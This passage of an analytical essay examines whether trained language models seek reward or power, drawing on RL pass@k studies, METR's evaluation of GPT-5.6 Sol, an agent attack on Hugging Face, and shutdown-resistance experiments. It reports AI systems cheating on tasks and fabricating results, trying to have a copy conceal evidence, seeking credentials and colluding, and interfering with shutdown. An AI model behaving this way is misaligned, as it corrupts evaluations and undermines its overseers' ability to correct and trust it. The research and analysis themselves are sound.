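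The critic replied that a chatbot rewarded for the amount a customer pays might still do best by hacking computers and seizing control of the money. Turner accepted that the optimal policy for this reward might be very complicated, but said that instrumental convergence is a claim about most reward functions. The critic's example is more relevant to a designer, who chooses one reward function and must deal with its consequences, but it shows a danger of that reward rather than a tendency that all goals share.

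The critic also pointed out that we can add a log of the agent's past actions to the state of any environment. If the agent always has the same number of actions, every sequence of actions then leads to a different state, and no state has more POWER than another. The agent can do exactly what it could before, but the theorems no longer imply that it will seek power. Turner replied that the agent's design determines what it observes and how it represents its actions, so modellers can't choose the state as they please and we can check which model applies.

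This answer is good enough when the reward depends on something definite. If a program scores only the text of an answer, the text-only model is a fair description of the task. If an agent can use a computer and its reward depends on which files exist at the end, the model has to include the files, and the agent can lose options by deleting one or being switched off early. But we still can't tell from the design what goals the trained network has, and a network that learned from human text may have picked up goals about the world outside the conversation.

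### Does training add abilities or sharpen them?

In 2025, researchers began to argue about whether reinforcement learning teaches language models to solve new problems or only makes them more reliable at problems they could already solve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after training with rewards based on automatically checked answers. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

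Training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) while lowering its chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). Suppose a base model solves one problem half the time and another 2 per cent of the time. Averaged over the two problems, its pass@1 is 26 per cent and its pass@256 is almost 100 per cent. If the trained model solves the first problem 90 per cent of the time and never solves the second, its pass@1 rises to 45 per cent but its pass@256 falls to 50 per cent.

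Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with few attempts at each problem, but the base models overtook them with many. On a set of problems called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 per cent ahead at 128 attempts. On a hard mathematics competition, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could.

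The base model might have reached some correct answers by luck, so the researchers also read its reasoning. They found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it solved in a set of school mathematics questions, and for five out of six of the competition problems, after leaving out one unclear case. The base model also gave a fairly high probability to the trained model's answers, which suggests that training had selected from answers the base model could already produce. By contrast, a model that had learned from a stronger model's worked solutions could solve problems that its base model couldn't.

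A further experiment compared six reinforcement learning algorithms without a KL penalty. On test problems similar to the training ones, even the best algorithm's pass@1 was 42.6 percentage points below the base model's pass@256. During training, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell. An optimal policy for this objective would answer every training problem correctly at the first attempt.

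The penalised formula does not explain the fall in pass@256 either. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the formula raises the probability of a correct answer on every problem that the base model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. The optimal policy would therefore do at least as well as the base model at any number of attempts. The trained models must have fallen short of both optima, at least on the problems they could no longer solve. When Yue and colleagues added a penalty with β = 0.001, pass@1 stayed about the same but pass@128 was much lower.

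This result supports Ngo's view that trained models differ from optimal ones. It also fits the work on the effective horizon, since training found better policies mainly where the starting model already sometimes succeeded. But the models may not have explored enough. Having the model try 32 answers per problem instead of 8 improved pass@k slightly, and Yue and colleagues left open whether the trained model could overtake the base model with more training.

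Xumeng Wen and colleagues disputed this conclusion in 2025, arguing that a correct final answer is too weak a test because a base model can reach it by faulty reasoning. When they counted an attempt as correct only if an AI judge also accepted the reasoning, a trained model stayed ahead of its base model on recent competition problems, even with many attempts. The objection is reasonable for mathematics, where answers are often short numbers, but it depends on the judge. It is less convincing for programming, where Yue and colleagues found the same pattern, because a program is very unlikely to pass a set of tests by luck.

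Also in 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. They reported that it learned to solve some problems that its base model failed on every attempt, with the largest gains where the base model was weakest. During training, they repeatedly replaced the reference policy with the latest version of the model. According to the formula, if each round of training reached the exact optimum, two rounds at β = 1 would give the same policy as one round at β = 0.5. In the earlier example, the exploit's probability would rise from 56 to 99 per cent. Replacing the reference policy therefore lets a model move further towards both new skills and exploits.

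*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can extend a model's abilities, in this case training on a planned sequence of problems, or curriculum.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. If training raises a model's success rate from one in a million to one in two, we could say that it sharpened an existing ability. For someone who wants to know what the trained model will do, though, the model has gained an ability. The base model would need about 700,000 attempts for an even chance of success, and nobody in this dispute tested that many.

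The models in Yue and colleagues' study had at most 32 billion parameters, and AI systems have improved a great deal since. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises another outlet's report on this work, the models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. For example, when the models had to design new evaluations for METR, its staff found none of the designs useful. Nobody can write a program that checks whether an evaluation is useful, so training has no accurate reward for designing one.

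### Cheating on METR's tasks

A model can also get a high score without doing the task. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended mostly on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

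| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| counted as failures, METR's usual rule | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| counted as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates a robust measurement, and its tasks can't give reliable values as high as 270 hours. The first and last estimates differ by a factor of more than 20, so the model did far better at getting a passing score than at solving tasks within the rules.

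OpenAI also acknowledges in its own documentation "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results", as quoted in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026).

People who study optimal policies predicted this kind of behaviour. Like the cleaning robot that covers its camera, the model found a way to satisfy the measure but not the intention behind it. But the evidence doesn't show that it wanted reward. Turner would class at least the use of a leaked answer as specification gaming rather than interference with the reward signal. Training may have rewarded similar tricks that nobody detected, and so taught the model a habit of looking for them. METR adds that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

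We can't use the formula to decide between these explanations. To calculate the optimal rate of cheating, we would need to know the rewards in OpenAI's training, the strength of any penalty and how often the reference policy cheated, and METR's evaluation supplies none of these.

METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. An optimal policy for getting reward from a watchful grader would hide its cheating whenever exposure would reduce its reward. However, OpenAI had also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR says it might become more worried if later models seem to cheat much less, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

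### What the Hugging Face agents wanted

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gives a more detailed record of agents pursuing a score. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' written reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They concluded that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by wanting to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

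The researchers had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives. The model labelled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. It labelled understanding the scorer as the main motive of about 60 per cent, and finding solutions or records as the main motive of about 30 per cent. The researchers didn't have time to check these labels closely. The sample also includes only agents that joined, so we can't use it to estimate how common these motives were among the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had started.

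Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way. They believed that the scorer would read a record of their actions and disqualify them for using a forbidden method. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so they could have got full marks without the attack. An optimal policy for the actual evaluation would have submitted an answer and stopped. The agents instead pursued a score under a mistaken belief about how the scorer worked.

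This is closer to reward-seeking than the cheating METR found in June, because many agents wanted to influence the scorer itself. It also fits the prediction that capable agents will acquire resources as a step towards other goals. Of the 100 cases, 66 are labelled as showing a broader interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or login credentials. However, Turner's 2025 test would not settle whether the agents were seeking reward, because agents with an impossible task couldn't choose the task over the reward.

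Some agents also risked or gave up their own chance of success to get information for others, which is hard to explain if each agent was only maximising its own score. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that Andrew Hall, a researcher at Anthropic, was struck by how far the agents put collective efforts above individual goals.

There are less dramatic explanations. Several of these agents believed they had already been disqualified and so had little to lose. OpenAI had also trained its agents to work with others in some cases, and they may have treated requests from other agents as instructions. Agents that cooperate out of learned habit would behave like this without trying to gain power for the group.

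Many agents also recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. In one exception, an agent asked the others whether it should email a researcher for access to data. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering, and the first didn't send the email. A policy that maximised only the expected score would have sent it if doing so raised that score.

Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how training produced any of this. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that independent investigators examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour. The incident supports the claim that trained agents can pursue scores very persistently, but without the results of such an investigation we can't tell whether they learned to value scores for their own sake or as a sign of having completed the task.

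### Shutdown experiments

The power-seeking theorems are mainly about shutdown, and researchers have tested whether language models resist it. In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of the non-profit Palisade Research gave models a series of easy mathematics problems on a computer the models could control. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut down the computer. The researchers then checked whether the model had interfered with the shutdown mechanism.

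Several models resisted shutdown in some runs. In an early test, OpenAI's o3 interfered in 7 out of 100 runs despite an instruction to allow the shutdown. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026) covers 13 models and more than 100,000 runs. The highest interference rate under an explicit instruction not to interfere was 97 per cent, while other models rarely or never resisted.

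Turner's early work predicted that a competent agent would avoid shutdown if staying on helped it achieve its goal. In this experiment, a model has to stay on to finish the remaining problems, so it could resist shutdown without valuing its own survival. The experiment doesn't test the stronger claim that most goals lead agents to avoid shutdown, because the researchers gave the models a goal that shutdown would stop them from achieving.

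Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind proposed a simpler explanation in 2025. The models were instructed to complete the problems and to allow the shutdown, but were not told which mattered more. The researchers repeated the experiment with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and read its reasoning, which mostly concerned finishing the task. When they stated clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. The same wording stopped it in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

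This is strong evidence that those three models weren't trying to survive above all else, since an agent with that aim would have resisted under the clearer instructions too. It is also a problem for the theorem about training-compatible goals, which doesn't account for what a model has learned about following instructions.

Ambiguity may not explain every case. Schlatter and colleagues also tried clearer and more emphatic instructions, which changed how often models resisted shutdown but did not make every model comply. They found that models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that developers write, than when it was in the user's message. Developers generally train models to give the system prompt priority, so neither a drive to survive nor simple confusion about the instruction readily explains this result.
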